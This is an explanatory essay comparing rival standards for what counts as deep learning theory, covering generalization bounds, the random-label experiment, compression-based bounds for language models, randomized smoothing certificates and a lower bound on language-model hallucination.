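# Do toy models and empirical laws count as deep learning theory? Rival standards and the safety advances each can claim

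## Four standards for calling something deep learning theory

Deep learning theory is the effort to explain mathematically how artificial neural networks learn from data and why trained networks work as well as they do. Engineers found most of today's methods by trial and error. The people trying to explain those methods come from statistics, physics, experimental science and the reverse engineering of trained networks, and they disagree about which of their results deserve the word "theory". The disagreement is partly about vocabulary, but it matters to AI safety because what theory has done for safety depends on which results count as theory.

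Two publications from April 2026 show how much the lists can differ. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argued that a theory is emerging, and their evidence included idealized settings that a theorist can solve on paper and simple laws found by measurement. The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan (2026), in *Quick Paper Review*, was not convinced. He wrote in a reply to a comment on his review that toy models of superposition (small networks that show how a network can store more features than it has dimensions) had "arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory", since methods that grew out of them were in use at a frontier AI company. This comparison works only if the toy models don't count as deep learning theory, but a network simple enough for someone to work out exactly what it does is close to the first item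 on Simon and colleagues' list.

Chan also draws his boundary in an unexpected place. In the other thread he left toy networks out of deep learning theory, but he credited the theory of 2026 with scaling laws, which are curves fitted to measurements. He did so under another of his posts, *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), in reply to a commenter who complained of not knowing what "deep learning theory" covered and gave a list that included small worked examples.

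### What a network is and how it learns

A neural network is a function, f(x; θ), that turns an input x (the pixels of an image, a stretch of text) into an output through a series of layers. In the simplest design, each layer is made up of units, and each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear rule to it, such as replacing negative values with zero. The number of units in a layer is its width, and the units' outputs for a particular input are the network's internal activations. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the parameters, θ, and large models have hundreds of billions of them.

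Training starts from random parameters. A loss function L(θ) scores how badly the network does on a set of examples, and gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here ∇L is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as η, the width and the batch size (the number of examples used for each step). A language model is a network trained this way to predict the next word or word fragment in a text.

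Generalization is how well a trained network does on data it was not trained on. Researchers estimate it from the test loss, which is the loss on examples held back from training. A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence of generalization, since the network may have memorized them.

Simon and colleagues point out that anyone running the training can record every weight, activation and gradient, and that the update rule above is already the system's equation of motion, which other sciences have to infer. The system is still hard to understand because billions of parameters affect one another nonlinearly and the data have structure that nobody can write down. *thoughts on learning mechanics* (2026), an essay by a researcher in the field, similarly notes that people in physics usually found the special cases before the fundamental law, whereas in deep learning the fundamental law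 came first. Researchers disagree about what would count as understanding that law's consequences.

### Theorems and approximate models

Under the proof standard, theory consists of theorems with stated assumptions. It comes from statistical learning theory, a field that Chan dates from Leslie Valiant's work in the mid-1980s. A learner sees n examples from an unknown distribution and picks one hypothesis h out of a class H, for instance all the functions that a given network could compute. The theorist then proves that, except with small probability over the draw of the examples,

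test loss of h ≤ training loss of h + penalty(H, n)

The penalty grows with the richness of the class and shrinks with more examples. One measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of data points that the class can label in every possible way. According to Chan, deep learning theory in 2016 was the project of extending such bounds to deep networks. By that definition, work that doesn't lead to a bound hardly belongs to the field.

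Theorems are attractive because anyone who confirms that the assumptions hold can rely on the conclusion, even in the worst case. But requiring theorems excludes regularities that no one has proved, which make up most of what engineers know about language models, while admitting correct theorems about networks nobody would train. The organizers of *Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning (Sci4DL)*, a 2026 workshop at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, complained that rigorous theorems about optimization and generalization had so far covered only overly simplified settings.

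In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (University of British Columbia), Ren (2025) calls this kind of work math-like theory and contrasts it with physics-like theory. A math-like theorist wants guarantees about generalization, about whether training converges, or about which functions a network can represent. A physics-like theorist builds approximate models that explain and predict what networks do, giving up rigor to stay close to the systems people use. Ren thinks the field needs both but places the thesis on the physics side, mainly because practice moves so fast. Ren's example is fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a language model to a purpose. TRPO, a reinforcement learning method from 2015, came with strong guarantees. Direct Preference Optimization, from 2023, was proved equivalent to one of TRPO's successors, but only in an ideal setting, and language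 models may not fit its assumptions. For example, it is unclear whether a word and its context behave like an action and a state. More than a dozen variants of this and a related method followed, most within about two years, and many of them work despite dropping theoretical assumptions.

That is a good argument about what theorists can finish in time, but it does not change the reason for wanting a theorem. Someone who fears that an attacker will search for the one input on which a system fails needs a statement about the worst case, and a model of average behavior does not provide one, however accurate it is.

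Under the physics-style standard, a theory is an approximate mathematical model, judged by how well it predicts measurements. This approach comes from statistical physics, where theorists often simplify a problem by letting some quantity become infinite. Physicists derive the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, for infinitely many particles, and it describes a real canister of gas very well. Deep learning theorists do the same with the width of a layer. In an infinitely wide layer, they can track the distribution of the units instead of each unit, provided they shrink the initial weights as the width grows. Simon and colleagues explain that the rate of shrinking determines how the network learns. If the final layer's weights scale as one over the square root of the width, the internal activations hardly change in training, and theorists call the network lazy. If they scale as one over the width, the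 activations change substantially and the network learns features of its data, so theorists call it rich.

Real networks have finite width, but the distinction that theorists found at infinite width also appears in a network with 200 hidden units. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network of that size learns to imitate a "teacher" network with three hidden units. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the learning network's weights grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, they barely moved, although the loss still fell.

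A proof-minded reader will ask how large the error is at width 200, or at the width of a commercial model, and often no one has proved an answer. Much of this work assumes what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a computer's grid approximates a continuous fluid. They grant that nobody has made the hypothesis precise, let alone proved it, but say that little of the analysis of large models makes sense without it. By the physics-style standard, this is acceptable as long as the predictions are right. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* traces the older preference for proof to the computer scientists who long dominated the field, and suggests that they undervalued models that are less than rigorous but explain real data. The survey *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*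 (2026) likewise recommends physics-style reasoning to explain scaling laws, the choice of hyperparameters, and networks that fit their training data perfectly and still generalize. The standard does exclude theorems that no one compares with a trained network and curves that no model explains.

### Fitted laws and toy networks

The fitted-law standard counts a simple formula fitted to measurements as theory if it holds beyond the data it was fitted to, even if no model explains it. The precedents come from experimental science, where people used the laws of Kepler, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm well before anyone could derive them. A formula with enough free constants will match almost any set of points, so the test is whether it also matches new measurements at a larger scale or on a different system. Forde and Paganini (2019), in *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, argued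 that the field lacked the habits this requires, since researchers seldom stated and tested a hypothesis or estimated their statistical and systematic uncertainties. The 2026 ICLR workshop similarly called for controlled experiments that could confirm or refute existing theories.

One regularity in training shows how a result can move from one standard towards another. The sharpness of a network's loss is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network on a standard set of small images, using all the data at every step, and tracked the sharpness. As Simon and colleagues recount, it climbed and then hovered at or just above 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so a learning rate of 0.01 gives a plateau near 200. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

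If the loss along some direction is a parabola with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by (1 − ηλ). Once λ exceeds 2/η, that factor is below −1, so every step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges. Real networks do not diverge this way because their loss is not quite a parabola. Damian and colleagues showed in 2022 that its third-order terms turn the growing oscillation into a drift towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. Theorists have not yet explained why the sharpness climbs in realistic networks, though they have proved that it does in some much simplified ones. A supporter of the fitted-law standard could have counted the plateau as theory in 2021. By the physics-style standard, it qualified in 2022, with a derivation whose predictions match experiments closely. By the proof standard, it qualifies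 only for the simplified networks.

The toy-network standard comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks by finding the features they represent and the circuits that compute with them. A toy model is a simplified network or dataset built to isolate one effect. Under this standard, fully understanding a toy network counts as theory of large ones. A good result describes the mechanism, meaning what the network's parts do and how they combine to produce its behavior. A law for the test loss would not qualify, however accurate, because it doesn't explain what the network computes.

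There are two weak points here. The first is the word "fully". Simon and colleagues note that interpretability researchers have no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description, so whether someone has understood a network completely is partly a matter of judgment. The second is the step from small networks to large ones. Physicists often use toy models, and *thoughts on learning mechanics* gives the harmonic oscillator as the classic case, since it turns up in pendulums, the electromagnetic field and quantum field theory. But physicists know that it recurs because almost any system obeys the same equation when pushed slightly away from a stable resting point. People who build toy networks mostly lack such an argument, so they have to look for the mechanism in a large model, and until they find it there, the toy is a hypothesis about the large model.

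### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues call the theory they expect learning mechanics, by analogy with classical and statistical mechanics. It would describe how a network's parameters change during training, mostly through aggregate quantities such as the loss. They explicitly prefer accurate average-case predictions to rigorous worst-case bounds. Their case rests on five lines of evidence, including the limits and the empirical laws described above. Their main example of an empirical law is the scaling law, which relates a model's loss to its size, data and computation.

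Another is that theorists can solve some settings exactly. Deleting the nonlinear rule from every layer of a network leaves a product of matrices, f(x) = W_L ⋯ W_1 x, which can compute only linear functions. Its training is still nonlinear, because the weights multiply one another. In 2014 Saxe and colleagues solved that training exactly, for simple inputs and a special starting point, and found that the network learns the components of its task one after another, beginning with the strongest correlations between input and output. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions before more complicated ones. The resemblance is suggestive, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that each solvable model that keeps the nonlinearity captures only part of what happens, and that no common framework yet unites these models.

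Theorists have also made progress on hyperparameters. If an engineer doubles both the learning rate and the batch size and halves the number of steps, training follows nearly the same path. People already used this rule, and theorists recover it by treating gradient descent on random batches as an approximation to a stochastic differential equation, an equation for motion with noise. In 2022, Malladi and colleagues extended this approach to adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step for each parameter separately, and argued for a different rule, in which the learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size.

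The last line of evidence is universality. For instance, image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Behavior that so many systems share ought to have a simple cause. This evidence is less settled than the rest because, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge, the apparent convergence of different networks' internal representations depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

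They also take seven criteria for the finished theory from the mature branches of physics: it should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. A useful theory would, among other things, give AI safety work rigorous foundations. For example, they hope learning mechanics can establish when interpretability researchers are right to assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. A comprehensive theory would give a single picture of training, internal representations and final weights, but would not cover every detail.

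Of the seven requirements, "fundamental" is the most relevant to fitted laws. A theory may start from assumptions about weights or performance, but someone must eventually derive them from a first-principles description of training. A fitted law is therefore an intermediate step. In an interview released with the paper by Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Simon proposed to "widen" the idea of theory and described what the scaling teams at large AI companies do. They plot one hyperparameter against another and find an exponent that looks like two, to within the error bars. He called this a "protean version of theory" that is already useful, and said that a theorist given the result will often find a good reason for the two. No one can yet reliably explain the exponents of the scaling laws themselves across realistic settings. On a strict reading of the seven requirements, scaling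 laws would be data that still lack a theory, so Simon and colleagues are being generous when they count them as evidence of one.

The "humble" criterion, which requires a sound theory to include an account of where it fails, is a problem for the toy-network standard. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special networks, and they accept this in exchange for a simple picture of the large ones. If they are right, small networks can behave in ways that the laws of large networks do not cover, and an observation about a toy model may apply only to that model. They also assign most questions about meaning and mechanism to interpretability, which they regard as the biology of deep learning, with learning mechanics as the physics. Ren, by contrast, counts a well-known hypothesis about circuits in language models as physics-like theory.

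### What to ask of each case

Labels of this sort will not decide whether a particular result deserves credit. Chan's sharpest complaint about learning mechanics had little to do with labels: he thought that its main product so far was retrodiction, the derivation of results already known. (A few days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (2026), he allowed that parts of the work on infinite width and depth were much more interesting than he had thought.) One can check a complaint like that case by case, with questions on which the four standards place different weight:

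- What did the researchers derive, and from which assumptions? The proof standard depends on this, and a physics-style result can also look weaker once someone lists the approximations in it.
- What did they predict before anyone had measured it? A retrodiction can still explain something, but a theorist who knows the answer in advance can choose the approximations that lead to it.
- Where does the result stop holding? For a theorem the assumptions mark the boundary. For a fitted law or a toy network, somebody has to find it by experiment.
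- Does the result explain why the behavior occurs? A fitted law can pass every other test and fail this one.
- What safety work uses it? Safety credit is a justified claim that a piece of work led to a safety tool, a decision or a warning. It takes a traceable link between the two, since engineers sometimes reach the same tool by trial and error, or from a much simpler argument than the one that theorists later publish.

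## Proved bounds on generalization and robustness

Supporters of the proof standard have worked mostly on generalization, where it has a poor record. It has done better on robustness, the question of whether a small change to an input can change a classifier's answer. The records differ largely because the two kinds of theorem require different assumptions about a trained network.

### How a generalization bound works

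Suppose someone fixes a classifier before seeing any data and then tests it on m independent examples. Its error rate on those examples will probably be close to its true error rate, just as a poll of m voters will probably be close to the election result. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, guarantees that the true rate exceeds the observed rate by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2mε²).

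Learning spoils this argument, because a learner chooses the classifier after seeing the examples and will favor one that happened to do well on them. The theorist therefore requires the estimate to hold for every classifier in the class H at the same time. If the class has |H| members, the chance that at least one of them looks better than it is by more than ε is at most |H| exp(−2mε²). Setting that equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

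test error of h ≤ training error of h + √((log |H| + log 1/δ) / 2m)

Theorists call this uniform convergence, because training and test error have to come together for the whole class at once.

A neural network with 1.65 million parameters of 32 bits each belongs to a class of about 2 to the power of 53 million networks. With 50,000 training images, the penalty in the bound is about 19. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is true but excludes nothing. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. If 1,000 bits were enough to specify any network in the class, the penalty would be about 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

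Theorists in 2016 knew that their bounds were vacuous for networks. Chan recalls in *The paper that killed deep learning theory* that they hoped to find another measure of complexity by which the networks people actually train are simple.

### The random-label experiment

An experiment then ruled out most of the candidates. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, took CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. After that, nothing in a picture predicts its label, and a network can only fit the training set by memorizing it. They trained four networks with between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters: small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two well-known designs for image recognition, and two plain networks with one and three hidden layers of 512 units. They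 kept the hyperparameters that they had used for the true labels. With all explicit regularization off, the accuracies in percent were:

| Network | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

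Training on random labels took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as training on true ones, according to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. When Zhang and colleagues randomized some of the labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, but their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to the 90% expected from guessing.

They also corrupted the images but kept the correct labels. They shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, shuffled each image differently, or replaced the pixels with Gaussian noise. The networks fitted all of these. The networks started to fit noise images sooner than real photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a full-size Inception network reached 95.20%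 training accuracy on random labels. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing.

The small Inception network had a gap between training and test accuracy of 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. The class of networks, the training algorithm and the number of images were the same in both cases. A bound that depends only on these must give the same figure for both. To be valid for random labels, that figure must be at least 90 points, which is too loose to be useful for the network with true labels.

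This affects each of the main classical measures. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match random labels, and the experiment showed that networks match them almost perfectly. VC dimension fails for a similar reason. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained network, but it depends only on the algorithm and ignores how the labels relate to the images, so it is the same for real and random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) gives the same argument in reverse. If the networks that training can reach formed a simple class, the gap between training and test error would be small. Random labels force the test error to be high, so the training error would also have to be high, but it was close to zero.

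Zhang and colleagues also found that regularization, the various devices that discourage a network from overfitting, did not reliably confine training to a simple part of the class. Without any explicit regularization, the ImageNet network's test accuracy on true labels fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, still about 600 times better than guessing. With two common regularizers on, the network fitted 91.18% of the random labels. The exception was the small AlexNet, which failed to converge on random labels when they penalized large weights.

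"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" includes a short theorem showing that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labeling of n examples with d input values each. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network tested. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, but the paper's experiment shows that ordinary gradient descent finds them.

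### Bounds that depend on the trained network

The experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the particular network that training produces, because the network trained on true labels may be simpler than the one trained on random labels, even though both belong to the same class.

The easiest way to use this is to stop treating all members of the class equally. Before seeing the data, the theorist gives each network h a prior weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allows it the share δP(h) of the total chance of failure. The penalty becomes

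√((log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2m)

and now differs from one network to another. If the prior gives most weight to networks with short descriptions, then log 1/P(h) is roughly the size of the compressed network. This handles random labels correctly. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, and a network that reproduces them all has to store at least that much. Its penalty is then at least 1.07, so the bound is vacuous for a network that memorized everything, as it should be. A network trained on true labels could be much more compressible, and then it earns a real guarantee.

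PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds extend the idea from one network to a random choice among many. The theorist fixes a prior distribution before seeing the data, training produces a second distribution, and the penalty grows with the distance between the two. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) describe this as the way to resolve the random-label problem, because a good prior can reflect networks' bias toward the correct labels even though they are flexible enough to fit noise.

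Other theorists measured simplicity by the size of the trained weights or their distance from their starting values. In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter tested bounds based on these measures in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, until the networks classified 99% of the training images correctly by a wide margin. As the number of training images m grew, the test error fell in proportion to m to the power −0.43, but the bounds grew at least as fast as m to the power 0.68. With 256 times as much data, the error falls about elevenfold and the bound rises more than fortyfold. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting values when there were more images to fit. These runs updated the weights after each image, and the bounds behaved better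 with larger batches, but a measure of complexity that fails when batches are small probably doesn't capture what makes networks generalize.

Their second result is a theorem about uniform convergence in general. Chan explains the construction in *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, the sequel to his post on the random-label experiment. Each input has a few coordinates that carry a fixed signal and a very large number, D, that carry random noise. One step of gradient descent on n examples produces a linear classifier whose weights are the signal plus the sum of the n noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. The noise in a new example is almost perpendicular to all the noise vectors in the weights, so the signal determines the prediction, and the prediction is correct.

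Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set produces a dataset exactly as likely as the original, since the noise is symmetric around zero. But the classifier has memorized the original noise, which now pushes its output toward the wrong label and outweighs the signal. It therefore gets every reversed example wrong, although its true error is nearly zero. A uniform bound has to cover this classifier on typical datasets, including the reversed one, so it must allow for a gap of almost 100 percentage points between the error on a dataset and the true error. This holds even if the bound covers only the classifiers that gradient descent would choose.

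Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behavior in a network with 100,000 hidden units trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The network did well on new points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, accuracy on the moved points was zero, because the boundary between the classes bulged around every training point. They concluded that the networks were simple on a large scale and complicated on a small one. The networks generalize well because of the large-scale simplicity, but uniform bounds also have to cover the small-scale complexity, which makes them looser.

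They also proved that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in the settings they constructed. Their theorem applies only to those settings, and they note that uniform convergence may work if training includes explicit regularization. In a later doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) turned to an empirical method that estimates a network's test error very precisely from unlabeled data, without using complexity. Others moved to Bayesian accounts of generalization such as singular learning theory, which measures complexity by the shape of the loss around a solution.

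### Non-vacuous bounds for language models

Compressing the network first has made the most progress of any reply to both papers. In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues computed the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. They treated each document as one independent example. The proof requires a bounded loss, but the usual loss can be arbitrarily large on a single bad prediction, so they capped it by mixing a small amount of uniform guessing into the model's predictions. They then trained versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, in which a random seed and a fairly short list of numbers determined all the weights.

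For the compressed version with 124 million parameters, they proved that the model's first choice for the next token (a word or word fragment) is wrong at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, and its measured loss was 10.53 bits per token, against 4.35 for an ordinary GPT-2 of the same size. For the ordinary model, their method gave a bound of 70.76 bits, which isn't useful because random guessing has a loss of only 15.62 bits.

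Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, improved on this by counting tokens instead of documents. Tokens in a text depend on one another, but some versions of Hoeffding's inequality apply to sequences in which each item is random given the ones before it. The sample grows to 1.2 trillion tokens, so mild compression is enough for a meaningful bound. They tested this on Meta's LLaMA2 models, which write good text, by rounding each weight to two bits without retraining. They proved that the model's first choice of next token is wrong at most 47.50% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 58.26% with 70 billion.

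The larger model predicts text better but gets a weaker guarantee. With two bits per weight and 1.2 trillion tokens, the formula above gives a penalty of roughly 6 percentage points for the smaller model and 20 for the larger. That difference is greater than the larger model's gain in accuracy.

With the switch to tokens, the theorem bounds the model's loss when the contexts in the data stay fixed and only the next token is drawn again, so the guarantee doesn't cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this still requires generalization, since many different words can follow a given context. For GPT-2 models of several sizes, an estimate of the bounded quantity correlated at 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. They also showed that the bounds reflect more than word frequencies. A GPT-2 model with a long context got a bound of 7.6 bits per token, while the best table of short word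 sequences, which predicts from the last token alone, got 10.5.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, asked why larger models generalize better when engineers increase parameters and data together. They considered models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier measurements had found to be the best use of a fixed amount of computation. With N parameters stored at b bits each and D tokens, the complexity per token is

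C ≈ (N/D) · b · log 2

The bound on the gap between training and test loss has four terms: C times the logarithm of the vocabulary size, √(2C) from the mixing with uniform guesses, a term for how much the loss varies from token to token, and the loss added by rounding the weights. In a typical case with b = 3, they add up to about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss is around 2 nats, and uniform guessing gives a loss of about 11. In an evaluation on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the terms for variation and rounding shrank as the models grew. The two largest terms stayed the same because they depend only on the ratio N/D and the number of bits. The evaluation left out the 12-billion-parameter model because it no longer worked after rounding.

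They estimated the information in a model from its training curve instead of its size, to get a bound whose main terms also shrink. A model whose loss drops quickly and then levels off has absorbed less information than its parameters could hold. They found that this information grows only with about the square root of the model's size, so larger models have less of it per token. These bounds are looser than the others at the sizes they tested, but improve steadily with scale. The predicted rate of improvement assumes that the loss follows a scaling law, so a result that meets the proof standard takes one of its premises from the fitted-law standard.

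A model that had only memorized its training text could not have met these bounds, so they refute the strongest form of the claim that language models merely repeat what they were trained on. The bounds are much weaker as explanations. The measured gap between training and test loss is tiny for models that see each text about once, but the bound allows a gap of nearly 2 nats. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they show the complexity is low without explaining why, and they don't know why the training loss scales as it does. The bounds also don't answer the older puzzle about networks with more parameters than examples, since a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter has more examples than parameters.

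These bounds don't refute Nagarajan and Kolter either. In the constructed example, the classifier's weights contain n incompressible random noise vectors, and any valid bound for it is loose. Rounding or restricting the weights produces a different network, which may have lost such details, and the theorem covers that network instead of the original. This is enough if people use the compressed model, as they could with the rounded LLaMA2.

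The bounds offer little for safety so far. They concern average prediction error on text from the same source as the training data, while a safety team worries about unusual inputs and what a model does after further training. Lotfi and colleagues found looser guarantees for the chat versions of LLaMA2.

### Randomized smoothing

Researchers have proved a guarantee about attacks on image recognition networks. An attacker can usually make a network misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers proposed many defenses, and stronger attacks broke most of them. Some methods could prove that no small change to a given input would change the network's classification, but they did not scale to networks large enough for ImageNet. The exact methods could handle only networks with up to about 100,000 activations.

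Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analyzing the network. Others had proposed the method, with weaker guarantees. Let f be any classifier. To classify an image x, the method makes many copies of it, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs f on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. This majority vote is a new classifier g. Let pA be the probability that f gives the most likely class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every image within a distance

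R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

of x. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, and R is about 0.64.

The proof is short when there are two classes. An attacker shifts the image by some vector of length r, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. We know only that f answers A on at least a fraction pA of the original cloud, so we look for the f that fits this description and answers A least often on the shifted cloud. An argument from statistical testing shows that this worst f divides space with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. It answers A on a fraction Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) of the shifted cloud. A keeps its majority as long as this fraction is above one half,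 which means r < σ Φ⁻¹(pA). In the example, an attacker who moves the image by 0.3 can reduce the vote for A from 90% to 75% at worst, and the vote could fall to 50% only if the attacker moves the image by 0.64.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from pA and pB alone. For any shift longer than R, there is some f with the same pA and pB for which the answer changes. They stress that the theorem assumes nothing about f, because it is unclear which mathematical conditions modern networks satisfy. A network must still classify noisy images well to get a large radius, so they trained theirs on noisy images.

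Nobody can compute pA exactly for a network, so they estimated it from samples. For each image they used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. On ImageNet this took 110 seconds per image. At a radius of 0.5, their method classified 49% of the test images correctly with a certificate. Later researchers raised the figures by putting a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, in front of the classifier to remove the noise. The theorem still applies, because the denoiser and the classifier together are just another f. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes and reported the best results on this benchmark:

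| Radius | Certified accuracy, 2019 (%) | Certified accuracy, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 74 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 64 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 40 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 29 |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, compared with 500 in the 2019 experiment, so each of their figures could be off by about nine points. The gain is still too large to be due to chance. It came entirely from better classifiers and denoisers, and the theorem did not change. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also builds its classifiers on diffusion denoisers.

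The certificate has several limits:

- It covers small distances. A radius of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255. A rotated picture, a different camera angle or a sticker on a road sign will usually be much further away.
- It guarantees that the answer stays the same, which is no help if the answer was wrong to begin with.
- Large radii are expensive. Even if f gave the same answer everywhere, certifying a radius of four times σ would take about 100,000 samples, and a larger σ lowers accuracy. In the 2019 results, the classifier that was best at a radius of 3 got only 44% of unaltered images right.
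- An attacker may be able to force a refusal. The fast version of the method uses fewer samples and abstains when the vote is close, and a small change to the image can make it close.

The guarantee also covers only changes to pixels. Rewording a request to a chatbot is a discrete change, and text has no direct counterpart to Gaussian noise on an image.

Recent work has tried to reduce the amount of sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of it with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the input. It reports certification nearly ten times as fast. On CIFAR-10, with distance measured as the sum of the absolute pixel changes, it reports a certified accuracy of 81.0% at a radius of 3, against 29.2% for an earlier method with the same kind of noise. But the network is only approximately linear, so unless someone bounds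 the approximation error, the certificate holds only for the linear approximation. Relying on it for the network itself takes the same kind of trust as relying on a physics-style model.

### A lower bound on language model errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a bound in the other direction, a minimum for how often a language model states falsehoods. They compare writing with judging. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. In the simplest version, the theorem says

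rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The quantity δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the probability that the model gives to the statements it counts as true and their real probability. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, since a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

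The bound matters most for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. A model that always answers "I don't know" escapes the bound, but is a badly calibrated model of its training text.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance but often doesn't, and Kalai and colleagues blame evaluations for this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. Kalai and colleagues recommend that a benchmark state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

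This advice is sensible but depends very little on the theorem, because anyone can see from the scoring rule alone that it rewards guessing. The theorem does show that pretraining will produce errors even from perfect data, which makes it more urgent to stop rewarding errors afterwards.

### Theorems that hold for almost any model

The smoothing theorem holds for any function that sorts inputs into classes, even a decision tree. The bound on false statements holds for any model that assigns probabilities to text, even a table of word counts. The theorem on subliminal learning, by contrast, is about gradient descent from a shared starting point.

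There is a good case that such general results are not theory of deep learning. They don't mention layers, and gradient descent enters only through the informal argument that δ is small. Everything specific to networks is in quantities that someone has to measure, above all pA. The smoothing theorem assumes that a trained network recognizes a photograph under heavy noise. It doesn't explain why the network can, which is a question about deep learning. Cohen and colleagues thought it computationally infeasible to reason in any sophisticated way about where a large network's decision boundaries lie, and they presented smoothing as a way around the problem.

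However, if generality disqualifies smoothing, it also disqualifies most of statistical learning theory. The classical generalization bound at the start also holds for any class of classifiers, and no one in 2016 doubted that extending it to networks was deep learning theory. A further premise, that trained networks are simple in some measurable sense, was supposed to make the bound about networks. Theorists never derived that premise from the way networks train. In the bounds for language models, they measure simplicity by compressing the model and checking the file size, much as Cohen and colleagues measure pA by counting votes.

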